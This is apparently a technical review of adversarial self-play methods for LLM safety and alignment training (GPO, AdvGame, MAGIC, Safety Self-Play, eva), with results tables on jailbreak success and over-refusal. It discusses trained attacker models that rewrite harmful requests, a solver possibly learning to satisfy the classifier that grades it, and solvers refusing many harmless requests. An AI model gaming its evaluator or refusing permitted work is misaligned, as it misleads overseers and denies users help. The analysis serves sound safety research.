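| GPO with diversity reward | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

Most of GPO's improvement over RLHF comes with the diversity reward. Without it, GPO's lead is about 3 of the 700 prompts in BeaverTails and about 8 of the 360 in ToxicChat, which could easily be chance. An example in the paper shows why the reward helps. The prompt writer without it turned two unrelated prompts into almost the same request.

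The table doesn't include a solver trained on prompts that are diverse but not adaptive, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from following the solver's weaknesses and how much from more varied prompts. The results for the prompt writers are a little more informative. Zheng and colleagues tested the writers on three other models, starting from the Anthropic prompts. A writer trained with the diversity reward against a fixed solver succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 49% for the writer from the full game, so training against an improving solver seems to produce a stronger attacker.

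Two features of the evaluation probably make GPO look better than it is. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the tests, and Zheng and colleagues also name it as a source of the training reward. If it filled both roles, the solver may have learned partly to satisfy that classifier. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often the solver refuses harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

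### Does minimising reward favour impossible prompts?

GPO's own equilibrium makes precise the objection that a reward-minimising writer will pick impossible prompts. Without the diversity term, and with a solver that can set its behaviour on each prompt separately, the value of the game is

$$\min_x \max_y\, r(x,y).$$

The solver gives its best response to every prompt, so the writer settles on the prompt whose best response earns the lowest reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every response to one prompt scores 0. A writer that always produces that prompt is in equilibrium with any solver, because the solver can't raise its reward on the prompt and the writer can't find a prompt with a lower reward. The Nash gap is therefore zero even if the solver has learned nothing.

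Safety training mostly avoids this because the solver can nearly always refuse, so low reward goes with high regret. If a refusal scores close to 1 on every prompt, the value of the game is close to 1, and an equilibrium solver must score close to 1 on all prompts. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that every prompt in their safety game has a refusal or other fallback response with a reward of at least zero, the threshold for a safe response. If the solver gives a best response to every prompt, all its responses are then safe, because a best response can't score lower than the fallback. The proof is only this one step, so the result adds little to the assumption.

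The assumption can fail even in safety training. A classifier that sees the prompt along with the response may mark a good refusal as unsafe because the prompt is alarming, and training the writer to minimise reward would favour prompts that cause such errors. These cases should be exceptions, but for general helpfulness the assumption is wrong. The best achievable reward is much higher on an arithmetic question than on an unsolved problem, a request with contradictory instructions or a question about facts the solver cannot access. Zheng and colleagues hope to extend GPO to helpfulness and mathematical reasoning. With the present objective, the writer could most easily lower the reward there by asking questions without good answers, and the diversity term would only make those questions more varied.

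Safety games avoid the problem of impossible prompts because the solver can always refuse. But this also lets the solver win easily by refusing everything, so later systems mix harmless requests into the game.

### AdvGame: opposed players without a zero-sum reward

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, introduce AdvGame, in which the writer takes a harmful or harmless seed request and rewrites it without changing its intent. The solver should comply if the seed is harmless and deflect if it is harmful, by offering safe information on a related subject.

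A zero-sum game would reward the writer whenever the solver fails. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the writer's task too easy, because a prompt that reduces the solver to gibberish would count as a success, although it exposes no confusion between harmful and harmless requests. They swap the two goals instead:

| Seed request | Solver's reward is for | Writer's reward is for |
|---|---|---|
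| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so neither player is rewarded for it. The writer gains only when the solver mistakes one kind of request for the other. This rule blocks one version of the impossible-prompt strategy. A separate check blocks another by making a rewrite that changes the meaning of its seed automatically lose to one that doesn't.

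AdvGame's judge is a language model that compares two responses and picks one, because Paulus and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable than numerical scores. One round of the main version works as follows:

1. The writer produces two rewrites of the same seed.
2. The solver responds twice to each rewrite.
3. The judge picks the solver's better response to each rewrite.
4. The judge compares the two winning responses to decide which rewrite was the better attack.
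5. Both models train with DPO, the solver on its pairs of responses and the writer on its pair of rewrites.

Step 4 compares responses to different prompts, which is normally risky because reward levels vary arbitrarily between prompts. Here the judge treats both as responses to the same seed request, so the comparison has a common standard. The models that generate text in steps 1 and 2 use a moving average of recent parameters, which makes training more stable.

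Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B as solvers. Their main baseline was Self-RedTeam, an earlier system in which a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. In the table, lower is better for the three attack rows and higher is better for the rest.

| Test (%) | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
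|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN, attack success | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
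| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard, LLM judge | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

In the Qwen experiments, the solver became far safer, answered most harmless requests and lost no measurable general knowledge. The success rates of two automated attacks that adapt to the model and write readable prompts fell from 45% and 49% to 7% and 10%. A third attack, which produces unreadable text that AdvGame doesn't train against, still succeeded 25% of the time.

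The Llama results are more mixed. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, but the Llama solver rejected 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which are written to look like attacks. Its strong WildJailbreak safety score is partly due to this over-refusal. Its DAN score barely improved, and Self-RedTeam did better on that benchmark.

Their ablations on Qwen show which parts of the design matter. Lower is better in the first three columns.

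| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Writer not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Numerical scores instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training the writer helped, but it was the least important of the three. In the second row, the writer learned only to produce rewrites in the right format and never adapted to the solver, yet the solver reached 5.1% on HarmBench. Most of AdvGame's safety gain came from fresh rewrites, a good judge and stable training, and a smaller part came from the writer's adaptation.

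These ablations don't test the swapped rewards. The closest evidence comes from a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and GRPO. This version differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in having swapped rewards and two separate models. On Qwen, it scored 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The lower scores are an improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of having two models.

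### MAGIC and the price of a low attack rate

MAGIC also uses separate models for the writer and the solver, but trains both with GRPO and keeps the safety reward zero-sum. It prevents blanket refusal by penalising the solver for refusing harmless requests. Before the game, the writer learns from worked examples of rewriting, because a safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Wen and colleagues report that the attack success rate on WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The more revealing results are from their ablation, again on Qwen2.5-7B:

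| Version | WildJailbreak, attack success | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| Training on plain requests, no writer | 12.7 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen writer | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

Of the three trained versions, attacks succeeded most often against the solver from the full game. But the solver trained without a writer refused half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the one trained against a frozen writer did much worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. An adapting writer seems to have taught the solver to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more precisely. Adaptation helped in AdvGame too, but there it improved safety and left usefulness about the same. The MAGIC ablation also shows that GPO's safety scores mean little without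 a test on harmless requests.

MAGIC's benefits are less clear in two other tests. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. The success rate of multi-turn attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%, where an attack counted as successful if any of ten attempts worked.

### Self-play with a memory of past failures

In Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe, one model is both writer and solver. A judge scores each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the two roles get

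$$r^{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{\mathrm{score}-1}{4}, \qquad r^{\mathrm{def}} = \frac{5-\mathrm{score}}{4}.$$

The roles' rewards always add up to 1. If the model maximised their sum, it would have nothing to learn, so training has to credit each role's text with only that role's reward.

The new element is a pool of past failures, which contains harmful goals that the writer couldn't turn into successful attacks and attacks that the solver failed to resist. The system chooses what to replay by the priority

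$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours items with low rewards and the second favours neglected ones. An item leaves the pool once its reward passes a threshold. The rule tracks reward and not regret, so an item that no response can solve would stay in the pool, which is again tolerable only because a refusal is nearly always available.

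Training reduced the success rates of six attack methods on Qwen2.5-7B from between 39% and 95% to between 1% and 3%. Without the replay pool, the rates after training were 4% to 6%. But the model's score on MMLU fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 84.8% to 78.0%. It also refused 25% of the safe requests in a test of over-refusal. Other defences led to more refusals, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original model.

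Their ablation favours a shared model over separate ones, but Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both argue that sharing parameters makes the two roles interfere with each other. The ablation is not entirely reliable, since the full system's success rate for one attack on the Vicuna model is 10.1% in the ablation but 5.1% in the main results.

Wang and colleagues also claim that self-play produces diverse attacks without any diversity reward, which would make GPO's extra terms unnecessary. Their evidence is a high diversity score based on how much wording the attacks share. But the score can be high just because the writer starts from many different harmful goals, even if it disguises them all in the same way. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where they trained a separate writer and solver with GRPO. The solver reached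 competitive safety, but the writer's attacks became less diverse during training, and two recent techniques for preventing such a collapse didn't help. The writer was rewarded for successful attacks and prompt quality but not for novelty, so GPO's analysis would predict a collapse.

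## eva: selecting and rewriting prompts by reward gap

The solver can't fall back on refusing ordinary requests, so a prompt writer for general training needs a target other than low reward. Ye and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, built eva for this case. It uses the solver's own rollouts to estimate its regret on prompts, selects those with high regret, and has a language model write variants of them. With DPO training, eva raised the Arena-Hard score of Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, from 51.6% to 60.1%. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

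### The objective and the game

The first version of the paper begins with an objective that covers the prompts as well as the responses. Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability that the prompt writer produces prompt $x$. The objective is then

$$\max_{\phi,\,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

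The first part is ordinary RLHF on the writer's prompts. The last term keeps the writer close to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an idealised distribution over all the tasks people might give the model.

Taken literally, this objective wouldn't produce a useful curriculum. Both players maximize reward, so the writer's optimal distribution is $\phi(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{V(x)/\beta}$, where $V(x)$ is the solver's expected reward on the prompt minus its KL penalty. This would give more weight to prompts that the solver already handles well and to prompts where the reward model scores every response highly.

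Ye and colleagues don't optimise this objective directly, because nobody can write down $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and because training both players at once is unstable. They split the problem into two levels. At the lower level, the solver maximises the usual RLHF objective on whatever prompts it receives. At the upper level, the writer chooses those prompts, and its goal is now to maximise the solver's regret:

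$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(x,\pi)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Regret}(x,\pi) = \max_{y} r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

Only the writer's goal is new in this game. The solver tries to reduce regret, which is the same as increasing reward because the best achievable reward on a prompt doesn't depend on the solver.

The paper's formula for regret in this game reverses the two terms, subtracting the best policy's reward from the solver's. The result is normally zero or negative, so a writer that maximised it would favour prompts the solver has already mastered. The error has no practical effect because eva's estimate takes an absolute value. The paper's formal definition also compares the solver with the best policy under the KL penalty, which is a lower standard than the best possible response.

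As with the maze-building methods, an equilibrium of this game would minimise the solver's worst-case regret. This guarantee matters only for a solver with limited capacity or training. If we ignore the KL penalty, an unrestricted solver could reach zero regret on every prompt by maximising reward on any distribution that covers them all.

### Estimating regret from rollouts

Averaging a few rollouts gives an estimate of the solver's expected reward, but finding the best achievable reward would mean searching all possible responses. In its place, eva uses the best of several responses from the same solver, which is cheaper than training a second agent as Dennis and colleagues did. The offline version then subtracts the worst response's reward and the online version subtracts the average:

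$$\hat R_{\mathrm{offline}}(x) = \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i, \qquad \hat R_{\mathrm{online}}(x) = \max_i r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

The online estimate is closer to the definition of regret. It tends to be too low, because the best of a few rollouts can't beat the best achievable response. The offline estimate, the reward gap, is always at least as large as the online one and can be too high. Suppose the best achievable reward is 0.9 and the solver gets 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Its regret is 0.4, but the reward gap across six rollouts will be 0.8 about 97% of the time.

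Each estimate fits its training method. DPO in eva trains on the best and worst responses to each prompt, so the reward gap measures the contrast within the training pair. The online version uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

Both estimates favour prompts on which the solver's results are mixed. Ye and colleagues take mixed results as a sign that the solver can still learn. In their training data, the category of prompts with the lowest average reward also had the largest reward gap. At least for that category, choosing by low reward or by estimated regret would have led to the same choice.

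Ye and colleagues argue that the variance of the rewards cannot replace the reward gap. They report only a weak correlation between the two and say that prompts with the same variance can have very different gaps. This is hard to accept for six responses. If the gap is $R$, the variance of six rewards must lie between $R^2/12$ (one response at each end, four in the middle) and $R^2/4$ (three at each end). Two prompts with equal variance can therefore differ in gap by a factor of at most $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7), so the two measures should rank prompts in much the same order. Using variance does concentrate the sampling on fewer prompts, because variance grows with the square of the gap.

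### One offline round

The experiments draw on UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 prompts, most of them written by people. The solver first goes through one ordinary round of training on 10,000 of these prompts. eva then builds a new training set from the same 10,000:

1. **Estimate.** The solver writes six responses to each prompt. A reward model, by default the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, scores them, and eva records the reward gap.
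2. **Sample.** eva divides each gap by the sum of all the gaps and uses the results as probabilities for drawing 25% of the prompts, or 2,500.
3. **Evolve.** A language model rewrites each of the 2,500 prompts four times, which gives 10,000 new prompts.
4. **Mix.** eva fills 80% of the new training set with rewrites and 20% with original prompts, choosing at random within each group. That makes 8,000 rewrites and 2,000 originals.
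5. **Train.** The solver writes six responses to each prompt in the new set, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the solver to prefer the best response to the worst.

The round needs up to 120,000 responses, half to measure the gaps and half for training. No human writes or labels anything during the round, although the original prompts and the reward model come from outside the system.

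The sampling in step 2 only mildly favors prompts with large reward gaps. A prompt with twice the gap is only twice as likely to be drawn, whereas DARE's rule makes the probability fall off thousands of times faster. If the standard deviation of the gaps is half their mean, the average gap in the sample will be at most about 25% higher than in the whole pool. Many prompts with modest gaps are therefore still selected, which preserves variety and makes eva less sensitive to errors in individual gaps.

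Step 3 rewrites prompts with Evol-Instruct, a method from *WizardLM* (Xu et al., 2023) that uses a language model to produce harder instructions. For an in-depth rewrite, the model is told to add a constraint, deepen the question, replace general concepts with specific ones or require more reasoning steps. For an in-breadth rewrite, it is told to write a new prompt inspired by the old one. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so the four versions form a chain.

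Such a chain can end far from its starting prompt. One example in the paper starts with a request for pseudocode and then C# code for a distributed transaction manager, a program that coordinates changes across several computers. The first rewrite is mostly a wordier paraphrase, with an added request for comments in the code. The second adds unit tests, and the third rearranges the same requirements. The fourth switches to a different task, a flowchart and Java code for a system that manages cloud services. eva measured the reward gap only on the prompt at the start of the chain.

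### A worked example

Here is the offline procedure on a pool of four prompts. The rewards are invented and lie between 0 and 1.

| Prompt | Rewards of six responses | Reward gap | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 0.92, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners without beans | 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.60 | 60% |
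| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Explain vaccines to a child | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.46 | 0.34 | 34% |

The gaps add up to 1, so each gap is also the prompt's sampling probability. A 25% sample means drawing one prompt, most likely the one about dinners, for which the solver can produce a good plan but often doesn't. The solver has almost nothing left to learn from the question about France, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is far too hard for it.

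The choice of estimate can matter a lot for a prompt like the vaccine one. Five of its six responses are decent, and most of the gap comes from the sixth, which is poor. Its best response is only 0.10 above the average, compared with 0.30 for the dinner prompt. If the online estimate were used as the weight, the vaccine prompt's probability would fall to about 23%, and the dinner prompt's would rise to about 70%.

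Suppose eva draws the dinner prompt and the language model adds constraints: "Plan a week of vegetarian dinners without beans. Each meal must take under 30 minutes, and all the ingredients must come from one shopping trip on Sunday." The new prompt might be excellent, with rewards ranging from 0.30 to 0.80 because only some of the solver's responses account for fresh herbs not lasting until Saturday. But the solver might break one of the constraints every time and score between 0.20 and 0.24, a reward gap of 0.04, which is no larger than the gap for the Riemann hypothesis prompt. eva can include the rewrite in the training set either way, because it doesn't measure a rewrite's gap before choosing it.

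### The online version

An offline round measures all the gaps at once, so they become outdated as the solver trains. Online eva repeats the process after every training step, on batches of eight prompts. It stores the rewrites temporarily in a buffer that holds up to 3,200 prompts. The process has three phases.

In the warm-up phase, the solver trains only on original prompts. After each step, eva takes the four prompts in the batch with the highest estimated regret, generates four rewrites of each, and adds the 16 rewrites to the buffer. The phase ends when the buffer is full. The paper gives its length as 400 steps, but 16 rewrites per step would fill the buffer in 200.

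In the mix-up phase, eva samples half of each batch from the buffer, with probabilities that depend on estimated regret, and the other half at random from the original prompts. It again rewrites the top four prompts four times each. To keep the buffer at 3,200, it removes the rewrites that the solver has just trained on and then the oldest ones. Each step adds 16 rewrites, but the solver trains on only four, so about three quarters of the rewrites produced in this phase will be discarded unused.

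Once the original prompts run out, the bootstrap phase begins, and every batch comes entirely from the buffer. The top four prompts now yield two rewrites each, so eight prompts enter the buffer at each step and eight leave. All the new prompts in this phase are rewrites of earlier rewrites, with nothing to keep them close to the human-written prompts that made up half of every batch in the mix-up phase.

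Choosing from the buffer by estimated regret is difficult for new rewrites, which have no estimates of their own until the solver has responded to them. The system has to either run extra rollouts on prompts it may never use or give each rewrite the estimate of the prompt it came from. The second option again assumes that variants of a useful prompt are useful.

For the online version, Ye and colleagues also tried a broader set of rewriting instructions. The in-breadth ones include rewriting the prompt as if someone with a different background had written it, moving it to another subject and mixing in elements of another field. The instructions require prompts that people could understand and answer, which gives some protection against impossible tasks. In one arrangement, the language model writes several variants, a scorer picks the best for complexity and quality, and that variant becomes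 the starting point for the next round of rewriting. But the solver can always succeed or always fail on a complex, well-written prompt, so this scorer doesn't replace measuring regret.

### How far the theory covers the method

The writer in the game is a player that maximises regret, but eva uses a language model following fixed instructions. GPO trains its writer, whereas Ye and colleagues chose not to and leave that extension to future work. The prompts adapt to the solver only through eva's choice of which ones to rewrite.

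Because the writer earns no reward, it has no incentive to repeat one successful prompt. But it also receives neither the rewards nor any criticism of the solver's responses, so it gets no feedback on whether its rewrites helped. Ye and colleagues consider this the main weakness of their rewriting step. They also expect that rewriting one prompt at a time limits variety.

Offline eva departs further from the theory by training on rewrites without testing them. Parker-Holder and colleagues, whose maze editor is the closest model for eva, ran their agent on each edited maze and kept only those with high estimated regret. It is also safer to assume that a variant resembles its original for mazes, where an edit moves a few walls, than for a chain of four rewrites that may end on another subject. If eva runs for several rounds, the sampling step can correct some of this, since a rewrite with a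 small reward gap is unlikely to be selected for further rewriting, but only after the solver has trained on it for a round.

The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover this procedure. At an equilibrium of the game, the writer puts all its probability on the prompts with the highest regret. eva instead samples prompts in proportion to estimated regret, and it can reach only the prompts that its rewriting instructions produce. The main offline result comes from a single eva round, which is hardly enough to expect convergence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may rule out an exact equilibrium, and they cite eva's experimental results as evidence of robustness. But those results are averages over benchmark questions, while the guarantee concerns the worst case.

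A reward gap of zero on every prompt wouldn't show that the solver had low regret, because a solver that always gives the same mediocre response to a prompt has no gap, even if much better responses are possible. The solver isn't rewarded for closing the gap, but training can still make a model's responses more alike, which would shrink the gap whether or not the responses improved.

### Which model wrote the prompts

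The name eva stands for "Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play", the title of the original paper. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), drops "self-play" from the title but keeps it in eva's full name. Its summary for general readers describes one part of the model proposing problems and another part trying to solve them, which suggests that a single model does both jobs.

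The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the prompts for the main experiments. Its appendix lists default models for rewriting prompts, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large proprietary model from Google, and Gemma-2-9B-it, the solver itself. The paper's first version also lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Ye and colleagues state that the method allows the writer and solver to share a network or be separate models.

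If Gemini wrote the prompts, "self-play" is the wrong term. The ICML abstract describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as orders of magnitude larger than the 9-billion-parameter solver, so the solver would be learning from tasks set by a much stronger model, which is closer to having a teacher than to playing against itself. None of Gemini's answers would enter the training data, so this would not be distillation in the usual sense, where a small model imitates a larger one's responses. The solver would nonetheless benefit from Gemini's skill in choosing constraints that make a request harder but still answerable. eva's results would still show that a developer can get useful training prompts without asking people for more, but they would be weaker evidence that a model can improve by setting its own tasks.

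If Gemma wrote the prompts, the term "asymmetric self-play" fits better, though still loosely. Earlier researchers used it for a setup in which one player sets tasks, the other attempts them, and both learn, but eva's writer doesn't learn. The default writer listed in the appendix is also the released version of Gemma rather than the solver's latest checkpoint, so the writer may have stayed the same while the solver improved.

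## What eva's ablations show

With DPO, eva raised Gemma's Arena-Hard score from 51.6% to 60.1%. The higher-scoring solver had trained for one more round, on prompts that eva chose, most of which were rewrites. Ye and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time. Together with a control run on new human prompts, these give a rough idea of where the 8.5 points came from.

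### Setup and sampling error

The DPO and RLOO experiments below all use Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM-8B reward model. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts drawn from about 200,000 user queries on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. For each prompt, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 compares the solver's response with one from an older GPT-4. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the solver wins. Gemma scored 41.3% before this training.

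Ye and colleagues also report scores on two other benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and its win rate here is corrected for response length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10.

If every comparison on Arena-Hard is a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

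All the solvers respond to the same 500 prompts, so some of the error cancels when we compare them. The standard error of the difference between two win rates is therefore lower than the 3.2 points or so it would be if they were independent. Suppose the judge's verdict differs between two solvers on 100 of the 500 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{100}/500$, or 2 points. On that assumption, eva's gain of 8.5 points is more than four standard errors, but a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues report only overall win rates, so readers can't calculate the actual standard error.

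This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of benchmark prompts. Training with different random seeds also produces somewhat different models, and the paper reports only one seed, with no error bars.

### A second round on human prompts

eva's solver had an extra round of training, so comparing its 60.1% with the first-round solver's 51.6% mixes the effect of adaptive prompts with the effect of more training. In offline training, a second round also gives the solver new responses to learn from, written by its improved version, and this could raise the score whatever the prompts were.

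To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues took the same first-round solver and trained it for a second round on 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma) | 41.3 | 8.81 | 8.32 | 47.1 |
| One round of DPO | 51.6 | 9.01 | 8.32 | 55.0 |
| Second round with eva | 60.1 | 9.04 | 8.75 | 55.4 |
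| Second round on new human prompts | 59.8 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 55.7 |

On Arena-Hard, eva's lead over the new human prompts is 0.3 points, which is one or two prompts out of 500. Almost any second round of reasonable prompts might have produced most of the 8.5-point gain. Still, eva matched 10,000 new human prompts without anyone having to collect them. With three other preference methods, it beat the same control by 1.2 to 6.1 points. Ye and colleagues' claim that eva is much more efficient than training on new human prompts holds for human effort but not for compute, because eva needs twice as many rollouts per round and a language model to rewrite prompts.

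eva does have a clear lead on the second turn of MT-Bench. Ye and colleagues' hypothesis is that the rewritten prompts have features in common with follow-up questions. But there are only 80 conversations, so the rise from 8.32 to 8.75 is 34 points in total, and two short puzzles that the paper prints as examples account for 15 of them. The judge's scores are also noisy. On one programming question, the solvers from before and after eva wrote practically identical code, and GPT-4 gave them 8 and 10. It marked the first one down for not addressing the requested running time, although both programs were faster than the user had asked for.

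Some of the other runs support the idea that a new round matters more than the prompts in it. A single round gave 53.2% on Arena-Hard with 20,000 human prompts and 58.9% with 60,000, both below the 59.8% from two rounds of 10,000. The idea fits less well with a run in which Ye and colleagues trained the original Gemma on the first 10,000 prompts and their rewrites together. That run reached 59.8%, far above the 53.2% for a similar number of human prompts. They don't say which version of the solver wrote the responses for it. If it was the first-round solver, better responses could explain the result. Otherwise, the result is evidence that the rewrites themselves help.

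### Rewriting and selection

The next table shows what happened when Ye and colleagues took eva apart. Every run starts from the first-round solver at 51.6%.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Sampled by reward gap, no rewriting | 55.3 |
| Highest reward gaps, no rewriting | 56.1 |
| Rewrites of prompts chosen at random | 57.5 |
| Rewrites of the prompts with the highest reward gaps | 59.5 |
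| Rewrites of prompts sampled by reward gap (eva) | 60.1 |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained. This version isn't adaptive, since the solver's performance doesn't affect which prompts it trains on. Choosing the prompts by reward gap added the other 2.6 points, so adaptation accounts for a bit less than a third of the gain.

A lead of 2.6 points is 13 of the 500 prompts. It would reach two standard errors only if the judge's verdicts on the two solvers differed on no more than about 40 prompts, which seems unlikely for two separately trained models. But the reward gap also beat random choice on AlpacaEval 2 (55.4% against 53.4%) and MT-Bench (8.90 against 8.71), so I would guess the benefit is real, though its size is very uncertain.

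The 4.8 points that Ye and colleagues cite for the value of rewriting combine its effect with that of training on four times as many prompts. Selection without rewriting gave 55.3%, and adding rewriting raised this by 4.8 points. But the runs without rewriting used only the selected subset, a quarter of the 10,000 prompts, whereas eva trained on a full 10,000.

The table also lacks a second round on the original 10,000 prompts with neither selection nor rewriting. Without that score, it's unclear how much of the rise to 55.3% came from selection and how much from training again on familiar prompts with new responses. Ye and colleagues plot a longer training run on a fixed set and state that it doesn't recover eva's gains, but their tables don't include that run.

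The rewriting method seems to matter about as much as the choice of prompts to rewrite. Evol-Instruct, the default, gave 60.1%. A variant that asks only for more complexity gave 60.6%, and one that asks for higher quality gave 58.7%. Self-Instruct, which writes variations independently and here kept them about as long as the originals, gave 57.2%. Selecting prompts by reward gap and rewriting them with Self-Instruct did no better than rewriting randomly chosen prompts with Evol-Instruct.

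### Which signal to use

Ye and colleagues also kept the rewriting fixed and changed the weights that eva uses to sample prompts.

| Sampling weight | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward minus worst (the reward gap) | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |
| Best reward minus average | 60.0 | 8.85 | 56.0 |
| Best reward minus second best | 60.0 | 8.86 | 56.0 |
| Average reward | 58.5 | 8.76 | 55.0 |
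| Equal weights | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.4 |
| Inverse of average reward | 56.7 | 8.79 | 55.0 |
| Variance of rewards | 54.8 | 8.66 | 54.6 |
| Inverse of the reward gap | 52.3 | 8.64 | 53.8 |

The clearest result, in the last row, is that favouring prompts with small reward gaps left the solver at 52.3%, hardly better than before the round. That is 5.2 points worse than weighting prompts equally, while favouring large gaps was only 2.6 points better, so avoiding bad prompts may matter more than finding the best ones. Small gaps plausibly hurt because when six responses get almost the same reward, the difference between the best and the worst is mostly noise in the reward model, and DPO trains on that noise. Most of the training prompts in these runs were rewrites, so the result somewhat supports eva's assumption that rewrites of a useful prompt tend to be useful.

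Favouring prompts with low average reward, as GPO's prompt writer does, scored slightly below weighting all prompts equally, and favouring prompts with high average reward scored slightly above. This is what one would expect if low-reward prompts are often unlearnable, but differences of about 1 point are too small to settle the dispute over reward minimisation.

The result for variance is hard to explain, because variance should rank prompts in much the same order as the reward gap, yet it scored 5.3 points lower and did worse than choosing prompts at random. Concentrating the sampling on fewer prompts probably isn't the cause, since the version of eva that took only the prompts with the highest gaps did that too and scored 59.5%. If eva can draw the same prompt more than once, a few prompts with very high variance might have filled much of the training set. If that didn't happen, the most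 likely explanation is that two training runs can differ by several points for reasons that have little to do with the prompts. The 2.6-point benefit of the reward gap would then be within the noise.

### The RLOO results

Online eva has a higher headline score, 62.4%. All the runs below start from the original Gemma.

| Method | Training prompts | Human prompts in the pool | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
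|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 10,000 | 10,000 | 52.6 | 8.68 | 54.2 |
| RLOO with eva | 10,000 | 10,000 | 57.3 | 8.87 | 55.0 |
| RLOO with eva | 20,000 | 10,000 | 60.5 | 8.96 | 57.1 |
| RLOO with eva | 30,000 | 10,000 | 62.4 | 9.09 | 61.0 |
| RLOO | 60,000 | 60,000 | 62.7 | 9.07 | 62.9 |

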